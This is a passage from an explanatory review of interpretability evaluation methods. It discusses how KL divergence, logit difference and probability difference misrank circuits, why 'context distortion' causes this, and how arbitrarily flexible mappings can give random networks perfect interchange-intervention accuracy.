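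In half of the 959 misranked pairs, the circuit with the better KL score had an agreement rate at most 0.67 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. The gap was 5 points or more in 36 pairs. On most of these tasks, the agreement rate comes from 300 answers, so 0.67 points is two answers. A new set of prompts could easily reverse the order of two circuits that close, so part of the misranking rate is probably noise in the agreement rate.

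### KL, logit difference and probability difference on the same circuits

In an appendix, the researchers repeat the comparison on the same circuits, prompts and replaced signals, but they measure logit difference and the kind of probability difference that Hanna and colleagues used for the greater-than task. The table gives the share of pairs that each score misranked.

| Models | Signals outside the circuit | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
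|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | from another prompt | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Pretrained | averages over many prompts | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Pretrained | zeros | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| Semi-synthetic | from another prompt | 8.7% | 21.7% | 7.4% |
| Semi-synthetic | averages over many prompts | 12.0% | 23.0% | 10.5% |
| Semi-synthetic | zeros | 28.9% | 27.0% | 26.9% |

In the pretrained models, the choice of score changed the rate by at most 3.4 points, while replacing signals with zeros rather than with signals from another prompt more than doubled it. The severity of the swaps also mattered more than the score in the MNIST experiment.

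Logit difference did much worse than the other two scores on the semi-synthetic models, except with zero ablation. This is probably because these tasks have between 11 and 64 possible answers, and the score subtracts the average logit of the wrong answers from the logit of the right one. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5, one wrong answer has 6 and nine others have 0. The average wrong logit is 0.6, so the logit difference is a high 4.4, even though the circuit gives the wrong answer. This can't happen with two names, as in IOI.

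The study's counts give some support to Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to compute several scores, because a ranking is more reliable when the scores agree. Across all three kinds of replacement in the pretrained models, each score alone picked the better circuit, judged by agreement rate, in about two thirds of the comparisons where the agreement rates differed. All three scores picked the same circuit in about half of these comparisons, and were then right 79 percent of the time.

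### Why the rankings go wrong

The researchers blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals changes the circuit's operating conditions, and a circuit can score well because it happens to keep working with the replacements.

To test this, they took 100 pairs that KL had misranked on both groups of prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the full network's signals outside the circuits and checked whether KL now ranked the pair correctly, trying up to 50 sets of signals. In 96 cases, they found a set that corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore the missing signals going into about 5 percent of the components, often just one component.

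This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that the network's own signals, in particular, correct the ranking, because the experiment included no control with other signals and no attempt to overturn rankings that were already correct. If 50 attempts could also reverse most of the correct rankings, the experiment would mainly show that rankings of similar circuits are easy to change.

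### The yardstick is itself an all-or-nothing score

The study can't settle whether graded scores are worse than exact matching, because it judges scores by the share of answers that agree with the full network's. Like IIA, that measure counts each answer as either a match or not. The researchers acknowledge that some disagreement between such a measure and KL is expected, and treating it as an error by KL assumes that the answer is what matters. If the study instead judged scores by KL divergence on new prompts, KL would presumably look better and answer agreement worse.

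Logit difference and probability difference rise when a circuit favours the correct answer more strongly, even when it does so more than the full network. This is also a mismatch with the yardstick, which gives credit for reproducing the network's mistakes.

Even the semi-synthetic models, whose true circuits are known, don't provide a neutral test, because the researchers decide which circuit of a pair is better by answer agreement, not by whether it is the true one. On most of these models, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the network on every test answer, slightly more often than the true circuit did. The researchers note that a circuit can reproduce the answers without being the mechanism.

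The study also ranks circuits, which don't specify what any of their parts represent. The target is always the network's own answer, so the test never includes a counterfactual answer that the network would not otherwise give. The results are at most indirect evidence about hypothesized variables.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, uses logit difference for circuits and IIA for most variables, which fits the difference between the two kinds of claim. A circuit should reproduce the network's behaviour, and it can do so to varying degrees, while a causal model usually specifies which answer should follow a swap. The misranking study gives little reason to replace logit difference with KL for circuits in pretrained models, though its results suggest caution on tasks with many possible answers.

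### Perfect scores from a flexible mapping

A researcher who tests a variable must specify how the network's internal state encodes it. DAS assumes that the variable lies along one or more directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction and allows any invertible function that turns the internal state into a new list of numbers. The swap replaces some of those numbers with the corresponding numbers from the source input, and the inverse function turns the result back into an internal state.

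"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that any network can match any causal model perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map between the network's internal states and the causal model's variables can be arbitrarily complex. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states, and that the remaining layers can produce every possible output from some internal state. The paper's definition of a match also requires the network and the causal model to give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

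The small network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are true shows how this can happen. It adds two numbers and compares the total with a threshold. A causal model that works quite differently also gives the right answer for all four inputs. One of its variables records whether at least one input is true, another records whether exactly one is, and the output is "true" when at least one input is true but not exactly one. A flexible mapping can make this model pass every swap.

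1. The four inputs produce four different internal states, so each state identifies its input.
2. The mapping gives each state two new coordinates, one for each variable of the causal model.
3. A swap can create a combination that no input produces, for example "exactly one input is true" together with "no input is true". The causal model still predicts an output for this combination, which is "false".
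4. The mapping is free to turn the combination into any unused internal state, so it chooses one from which the network outputs "false".

The network matches the causal model on every swap because the mapping supplies the right state each time. For the same reason, the network would match any other causal model that gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues also repeated the original DAS tests on small networks, including the task with two pairs of shapes, and reached more than 80 percent IIA in networks with random weights. They then tested Pythia models of several sizes on IOI. Their mappings reached 100 percent IIA in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They could also align the IOI causal model with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve the task.

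With flexible mappings, the scores also no longer indicated where a variable is. In the original DAS tests, the first layer was easier to match with the causal models than later ones. This pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful mappings.

The proof doesn't apply when the mapping must be linear, so it doesn't make DAS meaningless. But Sutter and colleagues point out that although a more powerful mapping can find variables that a linear search misses, its success is weaker evidence, and they know of no principled way to decide how much power to allow. In their experiments, simpler mappings became enough to reach perfect IIA as a Pythia model trained, so the complexity of the mapping may be informative even when the score is not.

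Replacing IIA with logit difference or loss wouldn't help much. A mapping that can choose the internal state after a swap can choose one that makes the predicted answer very likely, so these scores would probably look as good as IIA. The researchers who proposed CAE say their score doesn't rule out a mapping contrived to pass, either. They expect that assigning each part of the system to only one variable, and disturbing the parts that the explanation leaves out, will give some protection.

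Two checks can expose part of the problem. A random network would fail on pairs that use the same input as base and source, because an invertible mapping leaves the state unchanged there. Such pairs are rare when researchers draw inputs at random from a large set, but they can report the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA for the same purpose. If the network solves the task, a researcher can fit the same kind of mapping to a copy with random weights. If both the copy and the trained network reach an IIA of 95 percent, the trained network's score is no evidence that training produced the variable.
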